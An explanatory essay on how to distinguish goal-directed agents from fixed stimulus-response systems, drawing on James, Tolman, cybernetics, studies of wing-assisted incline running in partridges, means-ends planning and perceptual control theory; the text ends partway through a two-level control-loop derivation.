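# Telling a goal-directed agent from a fixed stimulus-response system by how it changes its sub-goals and its timing

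## What the test asks and the terms it uses

A goal-directed agent works towards an outcome and changes its actions when they stop leading to it. A fixed stimulus-response system follows rules that tie its outputs to its inputs, whatever the outputs lead to. In familiar surroundings the two can behave identically, because good rules and good planning produce the same movements. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers of biology have therefore looked for the difference in unfamiliar surroundings. An observer blocks the usual means to an outcome, or changes when the actions have to happen, and watches whether the system finds another way to reach the same outcome.

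Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel to a shelf. It normally drives down a corridor 10 metres long, but today someone has closed the corridor. The other route goes through a door that opens only after the robot presses a plate in the floor. The plate is 5 metres from the start, the door is 8 metres from the plate, and the shelf is 1 metre behind the door, so the detour is 14 metres long. The robot may also have to adjust its timing. If the door opens as soon as the robot presses the plate and stays open for 10 seconds, a robot moving at 1 metre per second reaches it after 8 seconds and drives straight through. If the door stays open for only 6 seconds, the robot must cover those 8 metres at more than 1.3 metres per second. If the door opens 12 seconds after the press, the robot has to slow down or wait.

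If a robot delivers the parcel under these conditions, that is some evidence that it has kept its top-level goal (parcel on shelf), that it has adopted "press the plate" as a new sub-goal because pressing serves that goal, and that it has adjusted its timing to suit the door. None of these alone is strong evidence that the robot is goal-directed.

Persistence alone does not show that a system is goal-directed. A robot that pushes against the barrier in the corridor all night is persistent, and it will deliver the parcel if someone removes the barrier in the morning, but it has only one means of delivering it.

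The claim about the sub-goal is about why the robot presses the plate, and a single press can't establish that. An engineer may have written the rule "at a barrier, drive to the nearest floor plate", or the robot may have rolled over the plate by luck while wandering. The observer therefore also needs to see what the robot does when pressing the plate would serve no purpose. A goal-directed robot should leave the plate alone when the corridor is open, because pressing it would only add 4 metres to the trip. It should do the same when it has information that the plate no longer opens the door or that nobody wants the parcel delivered. A robot that keeps pressing the plate in all these cases is following a fixed rule.

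Changes in timing are the weakest evidence of a goal, since a heavy parcel or a weak battery will make any robot late. They start to count as evidence when the robot both drives faster if the door will open only briefly and waits if the opening is delayed. A built-in 4-second pause at the door would look like foresight when the delay was 12 seconds, but it would fail as soon as somebody changed the delay.

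The claims are stronger together because each has a different simple alternative explanation, and a rule about plates does not explain well-judged waiting. Even together they are not proof, because a designer who foresaw every combination of barrier, plate and door could write a lookup table, which lists each situation with the right action for it.

### The terms

The top-level goal is the outcome that a system keeps working towards while its methods change. A sub-goal is an intermediate state that the system pursues only because it helps to reach a higher goal. Means-ends reorganisation is replacing or reordering sub-goals and actions while the top-level goal stays fixed. Re-timing is changing when actions start, how long they last or how they overlap, to reach the goal under new conditions.

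A policy is the complete rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every history of inputs and actions. The probability of action a after history h is written π(a | h). Everything that acts has a policy in this sense, including thermostats and people, so finding that a robot "follows a policy" does not show whether it is goal-directed. That depends on what kind of policy it is and what produces it. In a stimulus-response system, the present input, perhaps with a short memory, determines the action through rules that do not refer to the value of the outcome. The robot with the rule about plates is such a system, even if its deliveries look sensible.

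Habits complicate the distinction because one animal can have both kinds of control. A habit is a learned response that continues when the animal no longer wants its outcome. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) takes the standard example from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, in which a rat learns to press a lever for a reward that the experimenter then makes unattractive. If the rat still presses, Dickinson counts the pressing as habitual. The same rat may have pressed the same lever with the same movement a week earlier, when its pressing did depend on the reward. "Goal-directed" therefore describes a piece of behaviour at a given time, and only loosely the animal as a whole.

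Feedback is the return of a system's results to its input. In the form relevant here, the system registers how far it is from the goal and acts to reduce that distance.

### From Romeo to the torpedo

The idea behind the test appears in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where the American psychologist William James compared iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever instead of going round it. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, soon climbs it. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water get trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog in the same place swims back down, searches, and comes out under the rim. James summed up the frog's behaviour as "the fixed end, the varying means". He predicted that if the conditions are altered, lifeless matter will end up somewhere else, whereas an intelligent agent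 will change its activity and end up in the same place. In the test, the closed corridor is the obstacle, like the card in James's example.

One of James's own examples is a difficult case. If a physiologist puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the physiologist then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger and the writer George Henry Lewes concluded that the spinal cord acts for a purpose, since a mere trigger would only have swung the stump through the air, as happens in some frogs. James left open whether this conclusion follows, and in his next chapter he compared the precision of these movements to that of a jumping-jack, whose legs must twitch at every pull of the string. Both descriptions fit the frog's behavior. Suppose nerve paths run from one patch of skin to both legs, and the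 second path comes into play while the acid still burns. The spinal cord would then switch legs without anything that could be called a plan. A single change of means is therefore rather weak evidence of a goal, particularly when evolution has had a long time to shape responses to the problem.

James saw a related difficulty for anyone who watches from outside. A man running to catch a train throws out his hands when he stumbles and shuts his eye against a cinder. All three actions are appropriate, but only the running is fully voluntary, so an observer can't tell which is voluntary from appropriateness alone. The observer can tell by watching whether and how each action changes when it stops working.

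In *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), the psychologist Edward Tolman made purpose measurable by defining it in terms of persistence and "docility", meaning teachability. Even *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, qualifies under that definition. Tolman's rats learned a route through a maze to a goal box, and when they met an obstacle on it, they found other routes.

Teachableness is an imperfect criterion because stimulus-response systems can learn too. Clark Hull, Tolman's opponent, granted in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937) that organisms vary their reactions at obstacles, anticipate emergencies and strive for goals. He tried to derive this behaviour from stimulus-response principles alone, in thirteen theorems from six postulates. To the extent that such a programme works, a rat that finds the new route on its tenth attempt shows only that rats can learn.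 The observer therefore uses a probe trial, which puts the system in a changed situation, and scores its response before it can learn from the result. Hull also argued that a theory deserves most credit when it predicts something nobody had investigated when its postulates were written, and for a similar reason an obstacle that a robot's designer anticipated is a poor test of the robot.

Machines entered the argument during the Second World War. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the founding essay of that field, the study of control in animals and machines, to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's work on an anti-aircraft predictor. The device was to forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. It was not a success, but the essay that came out of it, by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, gave purpose a definition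 that covers machines. A goal, for them, is a final condition in which an object reaches a definite correlation "in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock runs in good order but has no such final condition, so it is not purposeful. A torpedo that seeks its target is. The mechanism is negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the behaviour. (Positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, adds to the input and corrects nothing.)

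Rosenblueth and colleagues drew two further distinctions that bear on timing. The first is whether an action can be corrected once it has started. A frog's strike at a fly is over too quickly for any signal from the fly to correct it, so the frog must aim beforehand. The second is whether a system predicts or only follows. A bloodhound follows a scent, while a cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be, which requires it to deal with time as well as space. The parcel robot needs some of the cat's ability to predict, because it has to act on the state the door will be in when it gets there.

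The torpedo reduces only one error, its distance from the target. If a wall with a gap off to one side blocked its path, it would get stuck against the wall, as the filings do against the card, because going through the gap would first take it farther from the target. Simple feedback on the distance to the shelf will not discover the floor plate either. To do that, a system must reduce its distance to the plate for a while, while still keeping track of its distance to the shelf. Formal models of goal hierarchies describe how this can work.

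### Persistence, plasticity and the ball in the bowl

Philosophers of science such as Richard Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1977) tried to say what all goal-directed processes have in common. According to Okasha, Nagel identified two properties, persistence and plasticity. Persistence means that the system keeps to its course despite disturbances, because changes inside it compensate for them. Plasticity means that it can reach the goal by different paths and from different starting points. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent.

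Dung beetles are a more visible case. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea describe how a beetle rolls its ball away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal it. The beetle gets away whichever side of the pile it starts on, and it resumes its course after stones and bushes have forced it off. Dung beetles steer by polarised light from the sky, and when experimenters fitted them with small shields that hid the sky, they could no longer find their way out.

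The classic objection is that a ball in a bowl is both plastic and persistent, yet nobody supposes it has a goal. It is plastic because it comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the rim it is released, and persistent because it still comes to rest there if pushed on the way down. Albert Weiss gave a similar example in 1925, which Hull quotes with admiration: virtually every raindrop gets to the sea, by way of leaf, soil, brook and river, and one may call each stage a means to that end. Weiss thought human purpose involved the same factors in a more complicated form, so he did not intend the example as an objection.

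Nagel replied with a third condition, "orthogonality", taken from the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff. Roughly, the laws of physics must leave the disturbance and the compensation independent of each other, so that only the organisation of the system links them. In the bowl, the displacement of the ball determines the force that brings it back, so the two are not independent. In the parcel case, no law of physics leads from a closed corridor to a turn towards a floor plate. Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure and thinks the whole approach has failed. In his view, no version of it does all three of the things it needs to do, which are to exclude the ball, to pick out a single goal of a process, and to make sense of a goal that does not exist, as when a salmon heads for a home stream that has dried up. The actual behaviour of a system fits too many goals, so he would look inside the system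 for a state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour.

Babcock and McShea, by contrast, count the ball as goal-directed. For them even a rock falling down a well is goal-directed, if minimally, but it is hardly an agent, because the field that guides it lies wholly outside it. Agency depends on how much of the guidance comes from within. This answers the objection, but it makes "goal-directed" a very weak description. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) reject so weak a standard in *A Matter of Time*. They argue that persistence and a return to a preferred state cannot be sufficient for agency, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all display stable or recurrent behaviour. They also consider the source of the standard of success, which a cell supplies by maintaining itself and a user supplies by setting the thermostat. The parcel robot is like the thermostat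 in this respect. Its response to a closed corridor cannot change that, because the test concerns how a system pursues a goal and leaves open who gave it one.

James already gives a more practical reply. If a ridge across the slope of the bowl is high enough to stop the ball, the ball stays behind it, just as water stays behind a dam until it spills over. Nagel's plasticity covers reaching an outcome from many starting points on one landscape. Means-ends reorganisation is more demanding, because to reach the outcome, the system has to move away from it or do something that is useless in itself, and the ball does neither.

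Other fixed systems do not fail the test so easily. *Portia* spiders make long detours round obstacles to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and appear to have planned the route. Okasha cites experiments which indicate that the spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. An obstacle such as the ridge in the bowl therefore distinguishes agents from balls much better than it distinguishes them from spiders with a good rule. An agent can also fail the test. As Okasha points out, people whose first attempt does not work sometimes choose another means, but sometimes they change their goal or give up, and they are still agents.

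"Agency" here means goal-directed control: the system's own workings steer its actions towards an outcome and correct them when they go wrong. In *The Evolution of Agency*, the psychologist Tomasello similarly describes agents as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how to pursue them in the current situation and monitor the results. Agency comes in degrees. A robot that can find another route when a corridor is closed but cannot adjust to a slow door has some agency, and one that can do both has more. Babcock and McShea also treat agency as a matter of degree, but their measure gives a bacterium that swims about aimlessly more agency than one that follows a trail of food, because the aimless bacterium gets less of its guidance from outside. That ranking is unsuitable for a test of goal pursuit because it would favour a robot that ignores its parcel.

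Agency in this sense does not imply consciousness either. James took the choice of means as the mark of mind, but no one has to suppose that the torpedo of 1943 feels anything as it pursues its target, and Okasha's inner representation of a goal need not be conscious. A robot that presses the plate, waits for the door and sets the parcel on the shelf has shown something about how it controls its actions, but the test does not address whether the robot has subjective experience.

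## The origin of flight as an illustration

Birds descend from theropods, two-legged dinosaurs that ran long before any of them flew. Suppose a small feathered theropod that can't fly is running from a predator and comes to a steep boulder. Its feet slip on the rock. If it beats its forelimbs so that the air pushes its body towards the boulder, its feet grip and it reaches the top. As with the parcel robot, the top-level goal (here, escape) stays the same, but there is a new sub-goal, getting a push from the air. The timing of the forelimbs also has to change, so that they beat together and fast enough to move air.

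As told here, the story is about one animal on one afternoon, but almost the same words could describe a lineage over millions of years in which no animal ever did anything its parents had not done. The test is meant to detect reorganising by a single animal, as happened on the boulder. Flight is a useful illustration because biologists have measured the intermediate behaviour in living birds, and because it is easy to confuse a change made by one animal with a change across a lineage.

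### How flight may have begun

In the trees-down account of bird flight, the ancestors of birds climbed trees, glided out of them and later began to flap. In the ground-up account, running dinosaurs developed powered flight without a gliding stage. Both accounts face a difficulty that Dial, Randall and Dial (2006), in *What Use is Half a Wing*, trace to St George Jackson Mivart, who in 1871 challenged Darwin to say what half a wing was good for. Natural selection can preserve a half-built wing only if it is useful at the time, not because it will allow flight a million years later.

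The trees-down account requires ancestors that lived in trees. Dececchi and Larsson (2011), in *Assessing Arboreal Adaptations of Bird Antecedents*, compared the anatomy of theropods and early birds with that of living climbers and ground animals, and found that the theropods and *Archaeopteryx* grouped with the ground animals. According to *Evolution of avian flight*, a review of flight muscles, nobody has reported a living animal in which gliding gradually becomes flapping through small increases in wing movement. Gliding may still have led to flight in other groups. *The squirrel barrier concept* (2026) reports strong support for this in bats, given its reconstruction of denser air in that period.

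The doubt about the ground-up account is whether weak flapping would help a running animal. *Forelimb posture in dinosaurs and the evolution of the avian flapping flight-stroke* (2009) addresses this with the Strouhal number, St = fA/U, where f is wingbeats per second, A is stroke amplitude and U is forward speed. An animal that runs at 4 metres per second and beats its forelimbs 4 times a second with an amplitude of 20 centimetres has a Strouhal number of 0.2, near the bottom of the range in which birds and fish usually cruise. The paper's calculations indicate that even moderate wing movements produce some thrust, so the stroke could have evolved in small steps.

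Other proposals link the origin of flight to feeding. A dinosaur might have flapped its feathered forelimbs to startle insects out of hiding, or to keep its balance while it pinned struggling prey under its feet. In 2024 the ecologist Piotr Jabłoński and colleagues showed grasshoppers a robot built like the dinosaur *Caudipteryx*, and the insects fled more often when it displayed feathered forelimbs. This is evidence of how grasshoppers respond, but weaker evidence of what *Caudipteryx* did. Dial, Jackson and Segre (2008) object in *A fundamental avian wing-stroke provides a new perspective* that no living species uses its wings to secure prey, but a hawk that stands on a rabbit and flaps to stay upright looks very much like a counterexample.

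Kenneth Dial of the University of Montana proposed a different route to flight in 2003. In wing-assisted incline running, or WAIR, a bird flaps its wings while running up a steep surface, which helps its feet grip. The review *Reconstructing dinosaur locomotion* (2025) calls it "highly likely" that WAIR allowed even the most rudimentary wings to provide a benefit that selection could act on.

*The wings before the bird* (Dececchi, Larsson and Habib, 2016) modelled the mechanics of animals on the line from early theropods to birds to test whether they could have managed flap-running, WAIR or wing-assisted leaping. In the models, no animal earlier than Paraves, the group that contains birds and their closest relatives, produced enough force for any of the three. The 2009 paper on forelimb posture argues that living birds are too advanced to stand in for the first flappers. *Flapping before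 Flight* (2016) replies that WAIR is no more specialised than powered flight, and that the common ancestor of flapping birds could probably do it. But that ancestor already had good wings, so the reply does not settle whether much earlier animals could.

Recent fossils have made a single answer less likely. In 2026 Xuri Wang and colleagues described *Norellraptor barsboldi*, a feathered dinosaur 57 centimetres long. *Discovery of Exquisite Feathered Dinosaur in China* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that it probably flew, and its place in the family tree suggests that flight arose at least twice within Paraves. Its forearm also seems to have stopped developing early in life, the opposite of what happens in modern flying birds. *Norellraptor* was a microraptor, but in a June announcement from the Field Museum (2026), the palaeontologist Jingmai O'Connor had said that microraptors probably glided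 like flying squirrels and could not truly fly. *The squirrel barrier concept* counts at least three origins of powered flight among theropods, one of them leading to *Microraptor*. Some lineages may have lost the ability to fly. JNS's *Israeli-led discovery redefines how dinosaurs took flight* describes nine *Anchiornis* fossils with the irregular moult of a flightless bird.

If flight arose several times, different animals may have evolved it in different ways. The illustration holds whichever account is correct, because in all of them the forelimbs gain an aerodynamic function that helps the animal do something it was already doing.

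### Partridges on a ramp

Dial (2003), in *Wing-Assisted Incline Running and the Evolution of Flight*, studied chukar partridges, ground birds whose chicks can run on the day they hatch. A chick climbs textured slopes of up to about 45° with its legs alone, and on steeper ones it beats its wings as well. Using both, hatchlings climbed slopes of 50°, four-day-olds climbed 60°, and 20-day-olds ran up a vertical surface. Adults climbed overhangs of 105°.

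To test whether the wings helped the chicks climb, Dial left five chicks intact, trimmed the flight feathers of another five to half their area, and plucked those of five more. For the first week they all climbed about equally well, because their wings were still small. After that, the plucked chicks never climbed slopes steeper than 60°. The trimmed chicks kept improving but stayed 10 to 20 degrees behind the intact ones. On a smooth surface, even the intact birds could not climb a 50° slope, so the wings were not simply lifting them, and they also needed something to grip.

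Accelerometers on three adult birds running up a treadmill inclined at 55° measured how the direction of acceleration changes within a single wingbeat. In the first half of the downstroke, the bird's body accelerated upwards and forwards at a little over 3 times the acceleration of gravity. From then until about the middle of the upstroke, it accelerated towards the treadmill at about the same rate. The legs also work hard throughout, and *Mechanics of wing-assisted incline running (WAIR)* (2003) gives their peak force on a vertical surface as 175 per cent of the force in level walking.

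An accelerometer cannot show whether a push comes from the air or from the swinging weight of the wings. *Aerodynamics of wing-assisted incline running in birds* (Tobalske and Dial, 2007) therefore measured the airflow behind seven chukars on slopes of 65° to 85°. According to *Three-Dimensional, High-Resolution Skeletal Kinematics of the Avian Wing and Shoulder* (2013), such measurements confirmed that the air supplies the push towards the slope. Flapping during wing-assisted incline running is therefore a means to better running, and it works even if the bird cannot fly.

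In a 2003 paper, Dial described birds that tilt their wing-stroke to suit the slope. In 2008, he, Jackson and Segre found that much of this apparent tilt came from measuring the stroke against the bird's spine. They filmed chukars every two days from hatching to adulthood with four high-speed cameras, and calculated the angle of the plane that the wing sweeps out in the downstroke. Relative to the body, this angle averaged 79° in adults running up a vertical surface and 108° in level flight. Relative to gravity, the averages were 121° and 132°. The wing therefore moves in nearly the same way in both cases, while the body rotates around it.

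Dial and colleagues estimate that this stroke produces a force F pointing forwards and about 40° above the horizontal. On a slope of angle θ, the part of F that presses the bird into the slope is F sin(θ − 40°). On a vertical surface, this is about three-quarters of F. At 40° it is zero, which fits with the birds not flapping on gentle slopes. In level flight, the same force holds the bird up and drives it forward.

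Chicks develop a similar stroke early. On day 1 they crawled on all four limbs up slopes as steep as 60° (Dial's earlier figure for hatchlings was 50°). The limit rose to about 70° on day 5, 75° on day 8 and 85° on day 15. The researchers put the start of the adult-like stroke at around day 8, but on a 65° ramp the juveniles' stroke averaged 91° relative to gravity, compared with 118° for adults. The paper's main claim, that the stroke stays within a range of less than 20°, fits the adult averages but not the juvenile ones.

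### Old muscles on a new schedule

Gatesy, Dial and Middleton have suggested that running on two legs left the forelimbs free to become wings, since they were no longer needed for stepping. *Great expectations* (2025) describes this idea as partly undermined by the discovery of four-winged dinosaurs, whose front and hind limbs may have evolved together. Either way, the shoulder muscles that had once swung a leg had to lift and lower a wing.

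Much of the muscle timing used in walking survived the origin of flight. Goslow, Wilson and Poore (1999), in *Neuromuscular correlates to the functional reorganisation for flight of the M. Supracoracoideus*, bring together recordings of muscle activity from a monitor lizard, an opossum, a bat and a starling. The pectoralis, the large breast muscle, powers the downstroke of a wing. In all four animals it switches on at roughly the same point in the cycle, late in the forward swing of the leg or late in the upstroke of the wing, and drives the stroke that follows.

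The timing of the supracoracoideus, a smaller muscle underneath the pectoralis, has also changed. In the lizard it is active twice per stride, once while the limb pushes and once while it swings. In the starling its main burst begins late in the downstroke and continues into the upstroke, so it brakes the falling wing and then raises it. Its tendon used to attach to the underside of the upper arm bone but now runs through a bony canal in the shoulder to the top side, which lets a muscle on the chest raise the wing. Wu, Stidham and colleagues (2026), in *Critical innovations in the assembly of the modern flight apparatus*, conclude from fossil birds that the canal evolved in stages, beginning with a change in the joint between the shoulder blade and the coracoid, a bone that braces the shoulder.

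Goslow and colleagues wanted to know where in the nervous system the timing had changed. They applied tracers to the nerves or muscles of ten starlings, let them travel back to the spinal cord, and located the nerve cells that drive the supracoracoideus. These cells lay in much the same position relative to those of the pectoralis as they do in lizards and mammals. The researchers therefore inferred that the new timing came from changes in the connections onto the cells. They did not examine those connections, and they mention changes in the brain as another possibility.

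Timing differs greatly between lizards and starlings, but no individual animal made that change. Living birds adjust their timing much less from one task to the next. The adult chukars in the 2008 study beat their wings about 17 times a second on a 65° ramp and nearly 23 times a second in level flight. Pigeons pitch their whole bodies to take off and land, with little change in the timing of their wing muscles.

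### Selection, growth and the single bird

*The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* uses WAIR as an example to distinguish how a behaviour develops in an individual, what mechanism produces it, how it evolved and what function it serves. The test for goal-directedness needs similar distinctions, because selection over generations, growth in a chick and the choices of one bird can all give a limb a new use.

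Natural selection produced most of the bodily changes that made flight possible. In *Flights of Fancy* (2021), Dawkins says he writes as though birds had set out to solve the problems of flight like engineers, and explains that this is shorthand. Through mutation and the shuffling of genes, some animals happened to fly slightly better than average, so they left more offspring and their genes spread. Nothing in this process detects that running has failed and tries something else. Some of the parts used in flight evolved before flight itself. Napoli, Fabbri and colleagues report this for the wrist in *Reorganization of the theropod wrist preceded the origin of avian flight*, where they describe how one bone replaced another and now helps to steady the wingtip.

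A lineage does not meet James's description of a fixed end reached by varying means, because it has no fixed end in the relevant sense. Birds and microraptors may have evolved flight by different routes, but that does not make flight a goal of either lineage. The ancestors of ostriches lost the ability to fly, and this was not a failure. Okasha states the standard view that Darwinism rules out goals for the evolutionary process but is compatible with goal-directed behaviour in the organisms it produces.

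Engineers face the same confusion of levels. *The Road to Wanting*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, points out that an engineer selects the parts of a thermostat, while the thermostat only switches the heating on and off. The device does not contain the engineer's forecast of a warm house. In the same way, millions of years of selection for escaping predators do not show that a particular partridge is trying to escape. Formal definitions that identify agents by how they adapt also have to deal with this problem.

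The function a behaviour evolved to serve can differ from the goal the animal is pursuing. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial light indicate that they are keeping the light around them constant, but selection probably favoured the behaviour for a benefit that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators. The chicks in Dial's laboratory had no predator to escape from. In the flight tests, he and his colleagues motivated them by separating them from their siblings, which chicks try to rejoin. To find out what such a chick is after, an experimenter should therefore move the siblings rather than add or remove a stuffed hawk.

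Growth is easier to mistake for problem-solving, because it happens in one body and within weeks. Between hatching and day 20, a chukar progresses from climbing 50° slopes to climbing vertical ones because its flight feathers, muscles and coordination develop, in much the same order in every healthy chick. Practice may also help, but comparing intact, trimmed and plucked birds does not show how much. A chick that fails to climb a wall on day 10 and succeeds on day 20 has developed better wings, and its success alone is not evidence that it has found a new way to reach the same goal.

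The evidence from individual birds points both ways. Dial and colleagues report that adults that can fly choose wing-assisted incline running (WAIR) over flying to reach a raised refuge more than 95 per cent of the time, and that birds too exhausted to fly always use it. An exhausted bird that still gets to its refuge has kept its goal and changed its means. But the change is modest, because WAIR is already in the bird's repertoire and a rule such as "if the flight muscles are tired, run" would produce the same result.

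Other observations look more like a fixed response. Day-old chicks beat their wings vigorously on steep slopes before they have flight feathers, and birds on the smooth ramp kept flapping and slipping. Neither observation is conclusive. A hatchling may use its forelimbs for balance or crawling, and seven trials with older chicks whose wings had been taped down suggested that free wings help even before a chick can fly. The birds on the smooth ramp had nowhere else to go, because Dial's experiments were designed to find out how steep a slope a bird can climb and so offered only one way up.

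A probe trial would have to offer the chick another route. The experimenter could put its siblings on a platform at the top of a ramp that the chick has always used, cover that ramp with smooth paper, and set up a sandpaper ramp a few metres to one side. The chick would then have to walk away from its siblings before it could rejoin them. If it did so on its first attempt, and stayed on the usual ramp when that ramp was rough, its feathers and its ancestors' success in escaping predators would not be enough to explain its behaviour. If the siblings were on the floor, the chick should ignore both ramps.

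### When behaviour comes first

An individual's behaviour may still influence later selection. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed a mechanism for this in 1896, which biologists now call the Baldwin effect. Applied to WAIR, it would begin with some theropods discovering, by trial and error, that flapping helps them up a steep bank. They would survive more often than others, and the habit would persist in the population, perhaps because the young learned it afresh in each generation. Slightly larger feathers or stronger shoulders would then give an advantage that they would not give in animals that never flapped. Selection would spread those traits, along with any inborn tendency that made the habit easier to acquire. After many generations, the young would flap without having to learn it. Learning would not change the genes an animal passed on, so this is ordinary Darwinian selection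 in which behaviour affects which variations are useful.

The philosopher Karl Popper connected the idea more closely to goals. He thought that an animal's aims or preferences tend to change first, then its skills, and finally its anatomy. His example was the woodpecker, whose specialised beak and tongue would have been little use to a bird with no interest in insects under bark. *The Limitations of Large Language Models* takes a compatible view of flight, treating WAIR as one of the selective pressures that shaped the aerodynamic wing.

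The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson accepted in 1953 that the Baldwin effect could happen, but he saw little evidence that it was common or important. His doubt is hard to settle because an inborn behaviour shows no sign of having once been learned. Selection for the inborn version may also be weak, since animals born with a behaviour gain almost nothing if all the others can learn it quickly and with little effort or risk. The effect therefore needs learning that works well enough to keep the animals alive but takes enough time, effort or risk that being born with the behaviour is an advantage.

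Popper's version has a further gap when applied to flight. For a new aim to have come first, some theropod must have begun to flap on slopes because it gained something by flapping. But a mutation that made its forelimbs twitch whenever its feet slipped would have started the same chain of selection without a new aim. In either case, the hatchling chukar that beats its bare wings on a steep ramp would look the same today.

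## How a system can change its sub-goals and keep its goal

A chick that walks away from its siblings to reach a rougher ramp is pursuing two aims at once, one for the sake of the other. The torpedo could not do this because it corrects only one error. Psychologists and computer scientists have since proposed several mechanisms that can. All arrange goals in levels, but they differ in what passes between the levels, and therefore in what a system will do when its usual means fails.

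### Means-ends analysis

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Newell and Simon (1961) presented it in *GPS* as a simulation of human thought. Its main method is means-ends analysis. The program holds descriptions of the present situation and the goal, along with a set of operators, the actions it can take. Each operator has an effect and a precondition, something that must be true before the program can use it.

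The program compares the present situation with the goal and picks out a difference. It then looks up an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator's precondition holds, the program applies the operator and compares again. Otherwise, it makes the precondition a sub-goal and runs the same procedure on that sub-goal.

For the parcel robot, the difference is one of place, and the operator that reduces it is driving. The robot can't drive down the corridor because a barrier blocks it, and the robot has no operator that removes barriers. Driving through the door requires an open door, so "door open" becomes a sub-goal. Pressing the plate would open the door, but the robot has to be at the plate to press it, so "be at the plate" becomes a further sub-goal. The 5 metres to the plate are clear, so the robot drives there, presses the plate, and returns to its earlier goals. "Parcel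 on shelf" stays on the list the whole time. Every other goal is on the list only because it serves a goal above it, so the robot has no reason to visit the plate when the corridor is open.

Newell and Simon compared GPS with a student who thought aloud while turning one logical formula into another by fixed rules. When the student could almost apply a rule but one letter lacked a negation sign, he set about supplying the sign, which is the same move as driving to the plate. He also remarked that he should have applied an earlier rule to only one side of the formula, and GPS had no mechanism for reconsidering a step in that way. One student is weak evidence for a theory of thinking, but the psychologist Anderson (1993) also argued that means-ends analysis is the main form of human problem solving. He thought, however, that an inability to deal with variability had held back research in this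 tradition.

The method can go wrong when sub-goals interfere with each other. In a puzzle that the computer scientist Gerald Sussman made famous in the 1970s, block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that starts by putting A on B has to take A off again before it can put B on C. If it starts by putting B on C, A is stuck under both of them. Both sub-goals are correct, but the program has to undo whichever one it completes first. The door that stays open for only 6 seconds causes a similar problem. It is open when the robot presses the plate but closed when the robot arrives 8 seconds later, and a planner that doesn't track time cannot foresee this.

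### Tests inside tests

Tolman argued that rats form a map of the maze. His rival Edwin Guthrie objected that this leaves the rat "buried in thought", because knowing where the food is does not make it move. In *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) side with Tolman but accept Guthrie's objection. They report that the psychologist Karl Lashley once made a similar point to Wolfgang Köhler, who had studied insight in chimpanzees, by describing a magnificent new steel bridge in Alaska that led into impenetrable forest.

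They filled the gap with a unit called test-operate-test-exit, or TOTE. The system tests whether a condition holds. If not, it acts and tests again, and it exits once the condition holds. The test is a comparator, as *A Prefrontal-Hippocampal Comparator for Goal-Directed Behavior* explains, and it sits inside a feedback loop. The classic example, which TECFA's *Information Processing Theory (G. Miller)* summarises, is hammering a nail. The outer test is whether the nail is flush with the surface. While the nail sticks up, an inner unit tests whether the hammer is up, raises it if necessary, and then strikes. "Hammer up" is therefore a sub-goal, and it no longer matters once the nail is flush.

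This arrangement lets a system act for as long as it needs to. A carpenter doesn't have to know in advance whether a nail needs four blows or fourteen, because the hammering continues until the outer test is met. A system built this way will press a stiff plate for longer than a loose one without any rule about stiffness.

It is less clear where a new operation would come from. If the head flies off the hammer, the outer test keeps failing because the nail still sticks up, and the plan contains nothing else to try, whereas a person would pick up a stone. *Chunking of Control* gives a smaller example, in which the goal of making a note should survive the loss of a particular pen and notepad if a pencil and a paper serviette are available. Many everyday tasks also have no predictable order of steps. A cook, for instance, may find the eggs before or after the saucepan, so a list of steps cannot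 be what connects the parts of the task. Nested tests can supply the outcome that all the steps serve, but they need something like means-ends analysis to choose a different step.

### Loops that set the aims of other loops

A TOTE unit alternates between testing and acting, starting with a test. In the theory of William Powers, an American control theorist, feedback runs continuously and at every level at once. *A biopsychosocial model based on negative feedback and control* gives the example of steering a car to its destination, where the driver makes small adjustments to the wheel continuously rather than in stages.

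A thermostat's owner sets its reference value with a dial. The temperature is the controlled variable, which the loop keeps near the reference value despite disturbances. In an animal, according to the theory that Powers (1989) set out over three decades of papers in *Living Control Systems*, the output of a higher loop sets the reference value of a lower one. *The Take Control Course* describes a person for whom "being successful" sets the sub-goal of meeting deadlines, which in turn sets the goal of staying late to work on a project.

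Two levels are enough to show how this works. Suppose the parcel robot has a lower loop for the speed of its wheels and a higher loop for its speed over the ground. Part of its route is a moving walkway, so the two speeds can differ. Write p for what a loop perceives, r for its reference, d for a disturbance, o for the motor's output and G for gain, which is how strongly a loop responds to error. Then:

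Lower loop: p₁ = o₁ + d₁, with o₁ = G₁(r₁ − p₁)

Higher loop: p₂ = p₁ + d₂, with r₁ = G₂(r₂ − p₂)

The last of these equations links the levels, because the higher loop's error, multiplied by its gain, becomes the lower loop's reference. Solving for the values at which the loops settle gives

p₁ = (G₁r₁ + d₁) / (1 + G₁)

p₂ = (KG₂r₂ + d₂ + d₁/(1 + G₁)) / (1 + KG₂), where K = G₁/(1 + G₁).

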